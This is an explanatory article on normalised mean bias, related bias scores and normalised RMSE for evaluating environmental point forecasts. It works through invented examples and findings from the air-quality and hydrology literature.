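# Normalised mean bias, normalised RMSE and Pearson correlation as scores for point forecasts of environmental quantities

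## Point forecasts, observations and the idea of a skill score

Normalised mean bias, normalised root mean square error and the Pearson correlation are three numbers that summarise how well a series of forecasts agreed with later measurements. Scientists who forecast air pollution, river flow, temperature or wind often report them together. Normalised mean bias is the sum of the forecast errors divided by the sum of the observed values, and shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall. Normalised root mean square error is the typical size of an error relative to how much the observations vary. The Pearson correlation measures how closely forecasts and observations follow a straight-line relationship.

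Meteorologists call this kind of checking forecast verification; most other fields call it evaluation. *Forecast verification*, an online guide from a working group of the World Meteorological Organization, lists nine attributes of forecast quality taken from the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Three of them, bias, accuracy (how small the errors are) and association (how strong the linear relationship is), match the three scores fairly well. Skill is a separate attribute on the list and means accuracy relative to some simple alternative forecast. This differs from the everyday meaning of the word, which causes a good deal of confusion.

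These scores are widely used. *Compilation and interpretation of photochemical model performance statistics* (Simon, Baker and Phillips, 2012) reviewed 69 articles that compared air-quality models with measurements over the United States or Canada. Those articles most often reported mean bias, normalised mean bias, normalised mean error (the same ratio computed from absolute errors), and the correlation or its square.

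### Forecasts paired with observations

A point forecast is a single number for a quantity at a given place and time, for example 12 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air at one monitoring station tomorrow. "Point" refers to the single value, as opposed to a range or a probability distribution, and not to the location. Many forecasting systems instead produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same place and time whose differences express uncertainty. An ensemble has to be reduced to one number before any of the three scores can be applied.

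Scores are computed from pairs, each consisting of the forecast $F_i$ for occasion $i$ and the matching observation $O_i$, with $i$ running from 1 to $n$. A site is a place with its own series of pairs. One evaluation may cover a single site or several hundred, and the analyst must decide which pairs to group together. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026), for instance, scores wind forecasts separately for each station, year and lead time (the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it refers to).

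Jolliffe and Stephenson (2012) note in the textbook *Forecast Verification* that missing observations can bias the average score if they are missing for a systematic reason, but leave it roughly unchanged if they are missing at random. For example, if a river gauge fails during floods, the hardest days to forecast drop out of the series and the score improves.

### What environmental measurements look like

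Concentrations, flows and rainfall totals share features that affect every score. Helsel and Hirsch (2002) list these features for water data in *Statistical Methods in Water Resources*, a US Geological Survey textbook. Values cannot fall below zero, and occasional observations lie far from the rest, usually on the high side, so the distribution is positively skewed, with most values low and a long tail of high ones. The 2020 edition, by Helsel, Hirsch and colleagues, adds that water data tend to be more skewed than data from many other disciplines. Temperatures in degrees Celsius, by contrast, can fall below zero, which matters for any score with a sum of observations in its denominator.

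Forecasts are often made to predict rare high values, such as those during a smog episode or a flood, but these values are easily mistaken for errors and deleted. Helsel and Hirsch repeat a story that instruments had recorded unusually low ozone concentrations over Antarctica for about ten years before anyone discovered the ozone hole, because automatic checks threw such readings out.

Many environmental quantities are higher in one part of the year than in another. They also tend to show persistence, meaning that high values tend to follow high values from one day to the next. A forecaster who knows only the date, or only yesterday's reading, therefore has some information about tomorrow's value.

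Finally, observations have errors of their own. Simon and colleagues explain that when fine particles are collected on a filter, nitrate can evaporate, the filter can gain or lose organic carbon, and water can add weight. Some monitors for nitrogen oxides also respond to other nitrogen compounds. Even a perfect instrument samples the air around one point, whereas an air-quality model computes an average over a grid cell. Simon and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect a model to be more accurate than the instruments it is compared with. Most analysts ignore observation error, which is tolerable, according to the World Meteorological Organization guide, when that error is much smaller than the forecast error. Observation error is not always that small, and Jolliffe and Stephenson cite a 2008 study by Bowler in which it could lower a system's apparent skill by as much as an extra day of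 lead time would.

### Eight observations and their summary statistics

A small invented series is enough to show how the scores behave. Suppose a site records these values on eight days, in micrograms per cubic metre:

4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 50

Seven days are ordinary and the last is an episode. The mean is the sum divided by the number of values,

$$\bar{O} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} O_i = \frac{120}{8} = 15.$$

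The median is the middle value when the observations are sorted, or the average of the middle two when there is an even number of them. Here it is (10 + 12)/2 = 11. The mean is higher because of the 50. If the 50 were 18, the mean would drop to 11 and the median would not change.

A quantile generalises the median. The 0.25 quantile, or 25th percentile, is a value with about a quarter of the observations below it. With eight observations it falls between two of them, and linear interpolation is one rule for calculating it. This rule places the quantile for fraction $p$ at position $1 + (n-1)p$ in the ordered list. For $p = 0.25$ that is position 2.75, three quarters of the way from the second value (6) to the third (8), which gives 7.5. For $p = 0.75$ it is position 6.25, which gives 14.5. The interquartile range (IQR) is the difference between these two quantiles, 14.5 − 7.5 = 7, and measures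 the width of the middle half of the data.

The standard deviation is the other common measure of observed spread. It is the square root of the average squared departure from the mean,

$$s_O = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(O_i - \bar{O})^2} = \sqrt{\frac{1512}{8}} \approx 13.75.$$

The episode alone contributes $35^2 = 1225$ of the 1512 in that sum. Replacing the 50 with 18 would reduce the standard deviation to 4.58 but leave the IQR at 7. Statisticians call the median and the IQR resistant for this reason. Resistance is desirable if the episode is a nuisance, but not if it is the thing of interest.

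Textbooks and software differ on both measures of spread. Helsel and Hirsch divide by $n-1$ in the standard deviation and place the quantile at position $(n+1)p$. On the same eight numbers, their rules give a standard deviation of 14.70 and an IQR of 9. The choice of quantile rule changes the IQR by more than a quarter with only eight values, but the differences are usually negligible with a year of daily data. The text below uses the standard deviation of 13.75 and the IQR of 7.

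### Mean bias and root mean square error

The error on one occasion is $F_i - O_i$, positive when the forecast was too high. Mean bias (MB) is the average error:

$$\mathrm{MB} = \frac{(F_1 - O_1) + (F_2 - O_2) + \cdots + (F_n - O_n)}{n}.$$

To calculate the root mean square error (RMSE), square each error, average the squares and take the square root:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - O_i)^2}.$$

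The World Meteorological Organization guide gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts whose errors, in degrees Celsius, are 6, 2, −3, 2, 4, 3, 1, −2, −4 and −1. The errors sum to 8, so the mean bias is 0.8 °C. Their squares sum to 100, so the RMSE is √10, or about 3.2 °C. Positive and negative errors cancel in the mean bias, so it can be near zero even when there are large errors in both directions. Squaring prevents this cancellation but gives larger errors more weight, so the single error of 6 °C contributes 36 of the 100.

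Both results are in the units of the quantity, which is the main obstacle to comparing them with other results. Converting the ten temperatures to Fahrenheit raises the bias to 1.44 and the RMSE to about 5.7, although the forecasts are in substance the same. Anyone can convert those figures back, but no conversion exists between a river flow in cubic metres per second and a concentration of ozone. *Estimating aerosol particle number size distributions from PM2.5 with physics-regularized flow matching* (2026) reports RMSE for counts of airborne particles, which readers cannot compare with an RMSE for particle mass.

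Even for one pollutant in one unit, the same error can matter more at one site than at another. A mean bias of 3 micrograms per cubic metre is serious at a rural site where the average is 5, but slight in a city where the average is 60. Simon and colleagues make this point about clean and polluted environments, and add that readers need to know the typical observed magnitudes to judge whether an error is large. The usual remedy is to divide the error by a quantity that describes the site and has the same units. The Norwegian wind study divides both bias and RMSE by the mean wind speed at the station. Others divide RMSE by the standard deviation or by a quantile range. All of these methods remove the units, but the resulting numbers are not interchangeable.

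### Skill in the strict sense

Removing the units does not show whether a forecast was any good. A small error may come from a capable forecasting system or from a site where little ever happens. To separate the two, meteorologists compare the forecast with a reference forecast that takes no particular ability to produce, such as the long-term average (climatology) or the last observed value. If $S$ is the score of the forecast, $S_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the score of the reference and $S_{\mathrm{perf}}$ the score of a perfect forecast, the skill score is

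$$\mathrm{SS} = \frac{S - S_{\mathrm{ref}}}{S_{\mathrm{perf}} - S_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, puts it in words: the gain from using one forecasting system over another, as a proportion of the gain from forecasting the outcome perfectly. For a score whose perfect value is zero, as with RMSE, the formula shortens to

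$$\mathrm{SS} = 1 - \frac{S}{S_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

A perfect forecast gets 1. A forecast no better than the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value.

The classic example is a set of American tornado forecasts that Finley published in 1884. Jolliffe and Stephenson recount that 2,708 of the 2,803 forecasts (96.6%) were correct. But tornadoes were so rare that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 2,752 times (98.2%). If the score is the number of wrong forecasts, Finley's is 95 and the constant forecast's is 51, so the skill score is 1 − 95/51, or about −0.86. By this measure, Finley's forecasts were much worse than the constant forecast, but the measure treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad.

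A skill score means little unless the reader knows which score and which reference forecast it uses. For the ten temperature forecasts, the guide supposes a climatological temperature of 14 °C. Used as a constant reference forecast, this has an RMSE of about 7.1 °C, which gives a skill score of 1 − 3.2/7.1, or roughly 0.56. Using the mean squared error instead gives an equally correct skill score for the same ten days of 1 − 10/50.8, or 0.80.

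By this definition, normalised mean bias and the Pearson correlation are not skill scores, because neither uses a reference forecast. Normalised RMSE is a borderline case. When the divisor is the standard deviation of the observations, the score implicitly compares the forecasts with a constant forecast of the observed mean. That constant forecast has an RMSE equal to the standard deviation (dividing by $n$ in both), so its normalised RMSE is exactly 1. A value of 1 no longer has this meaning when the divisor is the IQR.

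Many writers use "skill score" for all of them anyway. *Combining Stochastic Parameterized Reduced-Order Models with Machine Learning for Data Assimilation* (2022) applies the term to correlation and to RMSE divided by the standard deviation. It calls a result unskilful when the normalised RMSE exceeds 1 or the correlation falls below a threshold, usually 0.5. The limit of 1 follows from the argument just given, but 0.5 is a convention. Other authors keep to the strict sense. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) defines skill scores as relative improvements over a reference forecast, and the aerosol paper lists its skill score separately from its RMSE and correlation. When a results table gives a skill score without a reference forecast, the number measures agreement with the observations, not improvement over another forecast.

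### Five invented forecasts

Here are five forecasts for the eight days at the invented site.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 50 |
| A | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 53 |
| B | 9.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 32.5 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
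| E | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Forecast A is 3 too high every day. Forecast B has the right mean, 15, but only half of each day's departure from it: $F_i = 15 + \tfrac{1}{2}(O_i - 15)$. Forecast C is 15 every day, the mean of the eight observations, which nobody could have known in advance. Forecast D is exact for the first seven days and then gives 14 on the day of the episode. Forecast E is 10 on all seven ordinary days and exact on the day of the episode.

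Real systems show these faults in less clear-cut forms, and which fault matters most depends on the user. Jolliffe and Stephenson contrast an electricity company, for which every degree of winter temperature changes demand, with a roads authority that only needs to know whether ice will form. Similarly, a health agency that issues smog warnings would want E, while a researcher estimating exposure on ordinary days would do better with D.

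## Normalised mean bias

In symbols, normalised mean bias (NMB) is

$$\mathrm{NMB} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - O_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} O_i}.$$

Most authors multiply the result by 100 and give it as a percentage. The numerator is the difference between two totals, so the formula can also take the form

$$\mathrm{NMB} = \frac{\sum F_i}{\sum O_i} - 1 = \frac{\bar{F}}{\bar{O}} - 1.$$

Software documentation from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, defines NMB from the mean forecast and the mean observation. NMB therefore depends only on the forecast total and the observed total. An NMB of +20% means only that the forecasts added up to 1.2 times the observed total.

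In the invented series the observations add up to 120. The five forecasts score as follows.

| Forecast | Total forecast | NMB |
|---|---|---|
| A (3 too high every day) | 144 | +20% |
| B (half of each departure from the mean) | 120 | 0% |
| C (15 every day) | 120 | 0% |
| D (exact, but misses the episode) | 84 | −30% |
| E (10 on ordinary days, exact on the episode) | 120 | 0% |

Three quite different forecasts get a perfect score, including one that predicts the same value every day. Forecast D is exact on seven days out of eight but gets the worst score.

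Timing cannot affect NMB, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swapping the first and last values of forecast E makes it predict 50 on day 1, when 4 was observed, and 10 on day 8, when 50 was observed. The forecast now raises a false alarm and then misses the real episode, but its NMB is still 0%.

Normalised mean bias measures the relative error in the total, which is enough for some purposes, such as forecasting how much water will reach a reservoir over a season or estimating how much nitrogen falls on a forest in a year. Hydrologists call the same ratio percent bias.

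Not every source that uses the name "normalised mean bias" divides by the observed mean. In the documentation of Solar Forecast Arbiter, software for evaluating solar forecasts, "normalized mean bias" is the mean bias divided by any number the user supplies. Sometimes the divisor comes from another model's output instead of observations. *A deep-learning model for predicting daily PM2.5 concentration* (2025) reports NMB among its scores and compares its forecasts both with ground measurements and with the output of CMAQ, an established air-quality model. Against CMAQ, an NMB of zero means only that the two models produce the same total.

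### Cancellation

The usual companion to NMB is the normalised mean absolute error (NMAE), which Simon and colleagues call normalised mean error:

$$\mathrm{NMAE} = \frac{\sum |F_i - O_i|}{\sum O_i}.$$

Taking the absolute value of each error stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. Forecasts B, C and E all have an NMB of 0%, but their NMAEs are 30%, 60% and 20%, respectively. Swapping the first and last values of E raises its NMAE to 87%.

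NMB and NMAE together show how much the positive and negative errors cancel. As a share of the observed total, the forecast's excesses add up to (NMAE + NMB)/2 and its shortfalls to (NMAE − NMB)/2. For forecast C, both are 30%. For forecast A, which is never too low, they are 20% and 0%. When NMAE equals the absolute value of NMB, all nonzero errors have the same sign.

Yu, Eder and colleagues (2006), in *New unbiased symmetric metrics for evaluation of air quality models*, took 2,771 pairs of modelled and measured concentrations of nitrate particles. They then scored only the 1,658 pairs in which the model was off by more than a factor of two. It was too low in 903 of these and too high in 755.

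The NMB of this set of failures was 0.06, with a measured mean of 1.45 micrograms per cubic metre and a modelled mean of 1.54. The NMAE was 1.19, so the average absolute error was larger than the average measurement. By the formulas above, the excesses were a little over 60% of the measured total and the shortfalls a little over 55%, and the NMB is the difference between the two.

When Yu and colleagues restored the accurate pairs, the NMAE fell to 0.77, as it should, but the NMB rose slightly to 0.09. Judged by NMB alone, the model looks better on the pairs it got badly wrong than on the full set.

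The errors that cancel often follow a pattern. A model can be too high every winter and too low every summer, or too high on clean days and too low on polluted ones. Forecast B shows the second pattern, with an NMB of +25% over the seven ordinary days and −35% on the day of the episode. Calculating NMB separately for each season reveals the first pattern. Splitting the data by observed level needs more care, because almost any imperfect forecast will be too low on the days with the highest observed values. Pooling sites also lets errors at different places cancel.

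### Asymmetry

For a quantity that cannot be negative, the lowest possible total forecast is zero, so NMB cannot fall below −100%. It has no upper limit. If every forecast is $k$ times the observation, NMB is $k - 1$. If every forecast is the observation divided by $k$, NMB is $1/k - 1$. Doubling gives +100% and halving gives −50%. A tenfold excess gives +900% and a tenfold shortfall −90%. (Simon and colleagues print 1000% for the tenfold excess, but ten times a total exceeds it by nine times the total.)

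Yu and colleagues illustrated the problem with two fictitious models, one that produced zero everywhere and one that produced exactly twice each observation. Their NMBs were −1 and +1, which are equal in size. But halving the second model's output would make it perfect, while the first model's output contains no information about the observations.

Ranking models by how close NMB is to zero favours underprediction. A model that predicts one third of the observed total (NMB of −67%) ranks above one that predicts double the total (+100%), although the first is off by a factor of three and the second by a factor of two. Setting equal limits of acceptable NMB on either side of zero favours underprediction in the same way. The effect is small when biases are small. An NMB of −5% is off by the same factor as one of +5.3%, and −20% by the same factor as +25%.

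Whether this is a fault depends on which errors should count as equal. NMB treats over- and underestimates of the same absolute size symmetrically. Forecast A, which is 3 too high every day, gets +20%, and a forecast that was 3 too low every day would get −20%. The objection is reasonable when errors are multiplicative, for example when an inventory puts a pollutant's emissions at half or double their true value. Air-quality modellers encounter such errors often enough that they have looked for alternatives.

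### Mean normalised bias

The names of the alternatives are easy to confuse. Mean normalised bias (MNB) contains the same words as normalised mean bias in a different order, and the order matters. NMB averages the errors and then divides by the average observation. MNB divides each error by its own observation and then averages:

$$\mathrm{MNB} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{F_i - O_i}{O_i}.$$

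NMB is also an average of these relative errors, but a weighted one:

$$\mathrm{NMB} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\frac{F_i - O_i}{O_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{O_i}{\sum_j O_j}.$$

NMB weights each day's relative error by that day's share of the observed total. In the invented series, the day of the episode has a weight of 50/120, or 42%, and the cleanest day has a weight of 3%. MNB weights every day equally, at 12.5%. Forecast D is 72% too low on the day of the episode and exact on the other days, so its NMB is 0.42 × −72% = −30% and its MNB is 0.125 × −72% = −9%.

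MNB keeps a few high days from dominating the result, which is useful to someone interested in ordinary conditions. However, very low observations can dominate it. If an instrument records 0.1 micrograms and the forecast was 1.1, the relative error is +1000%, although an error of 1 microgram may be of no practical importance. When the forecast is too low, the relative error can't go below −100%, so MNB tends to come out too high.

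Yu and colleagues show how much this can distort a comparison. They scored 11 models of sulphate particles against annual averages at nine island and coastal sites. Model D had an NMB of 0.38 and an NMAE of 0.53. Model F was somewhat better on both, with 0.18 and 0.43, but its MNB was 1.40, compared with 0.38 for D. Yu and colleagues attribute F's high MNB to a few low observations.

MNB can even have the opposite sign to the mean bias, as Simon and colleagues also warn. Sulphate model I produced a mean of 0.79 against a measured 0.98, giving an NMB of −0.20, but its MNB was +0.19. A reader who saw only the MNB would think the model produced too much sulphate. Simon and colleagues conclude that MNB often describes performance in polluted conditions poorly, which is a serious weakness because the field is mainly concerned with pollution.

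### Fractional bias

Fractional bias (FB) also works pair by pair, but divides each error by the average of the forecast and the observation:

$$\mathrm{FB} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{F_i - O_i}{(F_i + O_i)/2}.$$

AeroCom, an international project that compares models of airborne particles, lists both ordinary NMB and the FB formula on its evaluation website, but calls the latter "modified normalised mean bias". Despite that name, FB is closer to MNB because it normalises each error before averaging.

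The new divisor keeps each pair's contribution between −2 and 2, so a tiny observation cannot inflate the average without limit. It also gives overprediction and underprediction by the same factor scores of equal size. A forecast of twice the observed value scores +0.67, and a forecast of half the observed value scores −0.67.

In exchange, the scale becomes hard to read. AeroCom's description allows FB to be read as a percentage bias, which works for small errors only. A forecast three times too high scores 100%, one ten times too high scores 164%, and one a hundred times too high scores 196%. Yu and colleagues call the scale seriously compressed beyond ±1. In a set of slides by Yu and colleagues on the same work, they ask what a fractional bias of 0.60 is supposed to mean. (If every pair had the same ratio, it would mean forecasts 1.86 times too high.)

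They also object in principle to having the forecast in the divisor, because evaluation normally treats the observations as the truth. That argument is weaker where the observations are doubtful, as filter measurements of nitrate can be. In practice, a forecast that is too high also increases the divisor, which makes its FB smaller. Forecast A, 3 too high every day, has an FB of +27%, while a forecast 3 too low every day would have an FB of −43%. FB is symmetrical for over- and underestimates by the same factor, whereas NMB is symmetrical for those by the same amount.

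FB and NMB can have opposite signs. On the 1,658 bad nitrate pairs, FB was −0.27 and NMB +0.06. On the full set of 2,771, FB was −0.13 and NMB +0.09. Among the bad pairs, the 903 large underestimates had an average FB of −1.43, and the 755 large overestimates an average of +1.12. FB was negative because there were more underestimates and their ratios were more extreme. NMB was positive because it sums the errors in micrograms, and the overestimates added up to slightly more.

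The negative values seem less misleading than Yu and colleagues think. A model can produce slightly too much nitrate in total while its largest errors, measured as ratios, are mostly underestimates, and both facts may be worth knowing. But an FB of −0.13 is not evidence that the model produced 13% too little nitrate.

A further complication is that some fields use the name fractional bias for a formula built from the two means:

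$$\mathrm{FB}_{\text{means}} = \frac{\bar{O} - \bar{F}}{(\bar{O} + \bar{F})/2}.$$

This version is used in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Modeling of a Broiler House Microclimate*, which compares simulated air conditions in a poultry house with measurements. The formula subtracts the forecast from the observation, so a positive value means that the forecasts were too low. Once the sign is reversed, it always indicates the same direction of bias as NMB, because both depend only on the two means. Forecast A would get −18% by this formula and +27% by the pairwise one.

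New names for these scores are still appearing. In slides on the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service, the European system for forecasting atmospheric composition, Flemming (2026) tracks long-term performance with a "Mean Normalized Mean Bias", which could refer to more than one of the formulas above. Readers need the formula to interpret the value of any of these scores.

### The normalised mean bias factor

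Yu and colleagues wanted a score that treats ratios symmetrically, as FB does, without letting low observations or individual pairs distort it. Their solution, the normalised mean bias factor (NMBF), keeps the totals of NMB and always divides by the smaller of them:

$$\mathrm{NMBF} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\bar{F}}{\bar{O}} - 1 & \text{if } \bar{F} \ge \bar{O},\\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{\bar{O}}{\bar{F}} & \text{if } \bar{F} < \bar{O}. \end{cases}$$

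The absolute value of the NMBF plus 1 is the factor by which the forecast total is too high or too low. An NMBF of +1.2 means that the forecast total was 2.2 times the observed total, and −1.2 means that the observed total was 2.2 times the forecast total. The 903 large nitrate underestimates, with a measured mean of 1.92 and a modelled mean of 0.42, have an NMB of −0.78 and an NMBF of −3.58. An NMBF of −3.58 means an underestimate by a factor of 4.58, which is much harder to see from the NMB.

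The table compares NMB, FB and NMBF when every forecast is off by the same factor. MNB equals NMB in all of these cases.

| Each forecast is | NMB | FB | NMBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the observation | +900% | +164% | +900% |
| 2 times the observation | +100% | +67% | +100% |
| half the observation | −50% | −67% | −100% |
| a tenth of the observation | −90% | −164% | −900% |
| zero | −100% | −200% | −∞ |

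On the five invented forecasts the four scores differ considerably more, because there the errors vary from day to day.

| Forecast | NMB | MNB | FB | NMBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20% | +33% | +27% | +20% |
| B | 0% | +32% | +20% | 0% |
| C | 0% | +65% | +27% | 0% |
| D | −30% | −9% | −14% | −43% |
| E | 0% | +20% | +8% | 0% |

Forecasts B, C and E have exactly the right total, but their MNB and FB are positive because all three are too high on the cleanest days, when a few micrograms make a large relative error.

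NMBF contains no information that NMB lacks, because it equals NMB when NMB is positive and NMB/(1 + NMB) when NMB is negative. Errors of opposite sign can therefore cancel in NMBF just as they do in NMB, and both scores were 0.06 on the bad nitrate pairs. Yu and colleagues pair NMBF with an absolute error factor, which equals the NMAE when the forecasts are too high overall and divides by the forecast total instead when they are too low. They also tried a factor score that works pair by pair, but it was of little use, reaching −10.75 on the full nitrate set because some modelled values were close to zero.

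NMBF introduces a new fault, because a negative value is a share of the forecast total rather than the observed total. Forecast D missed 36 of the 120 micrograms, or 30%, but its NMBF is −43%, and a reader who takes that for an ordinary percentage will overestimate the shortfall. Because the divisor changes, equal errors in opposite directions also no longer get scores of equal size. A forecast that is 3 too high every day gets +20%, and one that is 3 too low gets −25%.

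*Regional Policies Targeting Residential Solid Fuel and Agricultural Emissions* uses both factors to compare modelled and measured annual averages of fine particles in China. Across the country, NMBF was 0.30 and the absolute error factor was 0.43. Both are positive and have the observed total as divisor, so the split given earlier applies and gives excesses of about 36% of the observed total and shortfalls of about 7%. In the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou, both factors were 0.13, so the model was too high at every site, to within rounding. In both cases, overestimates and underestimates within the year could still have cancelled, because the comparison used annual averages.

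### Observed means near zero and arbitrary zeros

These scores all divide by an amount, so "twice as much" must make sense for the quantity being forecast, and the amount must not be too small. Concentrations, river flows, rainfall and wind speeds usually meet both conditions, but three kinds of data do not.

NMB can mislead when the observed mean is close to zero. If a desert station records 0.5 millimetres of rain in a month and the forecasts add up to 2 millimetres, NMB is +300%, even though the forecasts correctly indicated that hardly any rain would fall. If the station records no rain, NMB is undefined. *Additive and multiplicative bias*, a tutorial for the verification software `scores`, notes that the software returns infinity for the ratio of the means when only the observed mean is zero, and "not a number" when both means are zero. An analyst averaging over many stations has to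 decide how to handle these values, and dropping them removes the driest places from the evaluation.

NMB is more misleading for quantities that can be positive or negative, such as the net exchange of carbon dioxide between a forest and the air or the eastward component of the wind, because it can look normal and still be meaningless. Positive and negative observations cancel in the divisor, so the observed mean may be small even where typical values are large. For departures from a long-term average, the observed mean is close to zero by construction. If the observed mean is negative, the sign of NMB reverses. With an observed mean of −4 °C and a forecast mean of −3 °C, the forecasts are too warm, but NMB is 1/(−4) = −25%.

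NMB is also hard to interpret on a scale whose zero is a convention, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose a site has an observed mean of 5 °C and its forecasts are 1 °C too warm on average. NMB is 20%. For the same forecasts in kelvin, the observed mean is 278.15 and the bias is still 1, so NMB is 0.36%. In Fahrenheit the mean is 41 and the bias is 1.8, so NMB is 4.4%. Converting micrograms to milligrams leaves NMB unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and the divisor by the same number, whereas moving the zero changes only the divisor. The scores tutorial demonstrates this by adding 1,000 to a set of forecasts and to the matching observations. Doing the same to forecast A and its observations would reduce its NMB from 20% to 0.3% without changing any of the errors.

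Fractional bias has the same weakness. The poultry-house study validates air temperature as well as airspeed and humidity, and one of its criteria for an adequate model is a fractional bias between −0.3 and 0.3. If the measured mean is 25 °C, any simulated mean from about 18.5 to 33.8 °C meets that criterion. If the analyst works in kelvin, the range widens to about −53 to 130 °C.

Taking logarithms brings the problem back, even for quantities with a true zero. Hydrologists sometimes take logarithms of river flow before scoring so that low flows count for more. The logarithm is zero when the flow is 1 in the chosen unit, so changing the unit changes the NMB. For an observed flow of 2 cubic metres per second and a forecast of 3, the NMB of the natural logarithms is +58%, but it is +5% when the same flows are expressed in litres per second. Yu and colleagues end their slides with a warning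 that relative differences depend on the units of the model and the observations.

*Generalized approach for using unbiased symmetric metrics with negative values* (Gustafson and Yu, 2012) extends NMBF and its absolute error factor to data with negative means, for which the original formulas are not valid. For example, if the observed mean is −4 and the forecast mean is −5, the original rule for a forecast mean below the observed mean gives 1 − (−4)/(−5) = +0.2. This value is positive even though the forecast is too low, and it implies a factor of 1.2 when the actual ratio is 1.25. The updated formulas give the same results as the original ones whenever the means are positive, so earlier values remain comparable with new ones.

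The extension solves a problem of sign, but the other two difficulties remain. No factor relates a forecast mean of +1 to an observed mean of −1, and a mean near zero still produces an enormous ratio. A formula based on ratios also cannot give Celsius temperatures a natural zero. A mean of −5 °C is 268.15 K, so the factor by which a forecast misses it depends on whether the analyst uses Celsius or kelvin.

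The simplest remedy for temperature is to leave the bias in degrees. WSWUP's *How are monthly station to gridMET bias ratios calculated?* describes software that compares weather stations with gridMET, a gridded weather dataset. For each month, the software divides the station mean by the gridded mean for every variable except temperature, for which it takes the difference between the two means.

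Even where a ratio is appropriate, dividing by it may not be the right correction. Dividing forecast A by 1.2 brings its NMB to zero, but the forecast for the episode falls from 53 to 44.2 and an NMAE of 10% remains. Subtracting 3 from each value would have made the forecast perfect. NMB is +20% whether the forecasts are 3 too high every day or 20% too high every day, so the individual pairs of forecasts and observations are needed to choose between the two corrections.

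## Root mean square error divided by a quantile range

Quantile-normalised RMSE is the RMSE divided by the distance between two quantiles of the observations:

$$\mathrm{NRMSE}_{a,b} = \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}}{Q_b - Q_a},$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the observed quantiles for the fractions $a$ and $b$. The usual choice is 0.25 and 0.75, which makes the divisor the IQR. A perfect forecast scores 0 and there is no upper limit. Forecast A has an RMSE of 3 and the IQR at the invented site is 7, so it scores 0.43.

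Malle, Reyer and colleagues (2025), in *When and where higher-resolution climate data improve impact model performance*, divided RMSE by the IQR to score 16 models of forests, rivers, lakes, other ecosystems and labour supply. They chose the IQR because it is less sensitive to outliers than the full observed range. Many of their results are percentage changes in the score when a model switches to more detailed climate data. At a single site with unchanged observations, the IQR cancels out of this percentage, so any other divisor would give the same result. The divisor matters when scores from several sites are averaged, because it determines how much each site counts.

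This score can be confused with its inverse, RPIQ (ratio of performance to interquartile range), which soil scientists often report and for which higher is better. *Estimation of Sugar Content in Wine Grapes* defines RPIQ as the observed IQR divided by the RMSE. Forecast A has an RPIQ of 2.33 and forecast C has one of 0.51.

Quantile normalisation, common in genetics, is a procedure rather than a score. It gives two sets of values the same distribution by replacing each value according to its rank. With the observations as the target, it would replace the lowest value of forecast A with the lowest observation, the second lowest value with the second lowest observation, and so on, which would make the forecast perfect.

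### Rival denominators

An NRMSE can be interpreted only if the denominator is stated, because the choice of denominator varies. *Learning to Forecast Crop Growth from Earth Observation Data* (2026) divides the RMSE by the mean observed leaf area. *Exploratory Analysis of Deep Learning Models for Forecasting Meteorological Parameters* (2026) divides it by the full range, the highest observation minus the lowest. The climate-prediction software climpred divides it by the standard deviation.

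Defaults in general-purpose software differ too. enstools, a package for ensemble forecasts, divides by the IQR unless the user selects the full range. The machine-learning library TorchMetrics divides by the mean by default, according to its documentation page *Normalized Root Mean Squared Error (NRMSE)*.

Zambrano-Bigiarini (2026), in *Goodness-of-fit measures to compare observed and simulated time series with hydroGOF*, shows how much this matters. The example takes ten years of daily flows in the Ega, a Spanish river, and creates an artificial simulation by adding about 10 to every value in the first half of the record. The RMSE is 7.11. As a percentage, the normalised RMSE of this one simulation is

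- 3% with the full range,
- 35.5% with the standard deviation,
- 44.9% with the mean,
- 47.1% with the IQR.

*Determining optimum plant density and nitrogen rate* repeats a scale that crop modellers use to rate normalised RMSE, in which a value below 10% is excellent and one above 30% is poor. The scale is meant for RMSE divided by the mean. A reader who applied it to all four figures would rate the same simulation excellent on one and poor on the other three.

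The invented forecasts show the same spread.

| Divisor | Value | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQR | 7 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 1.82 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation | 13.75 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 15 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 5th-to-95th percentile range | 33.4 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Full range | 46 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

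The forecasts rank in the same order (A, E, B, D, C) in every row because all five share the same observations and therefore the same divisor. The choice of divisor cannot change which forecast scores best at one site, but it changes how good that score looks and how the site compares with others.

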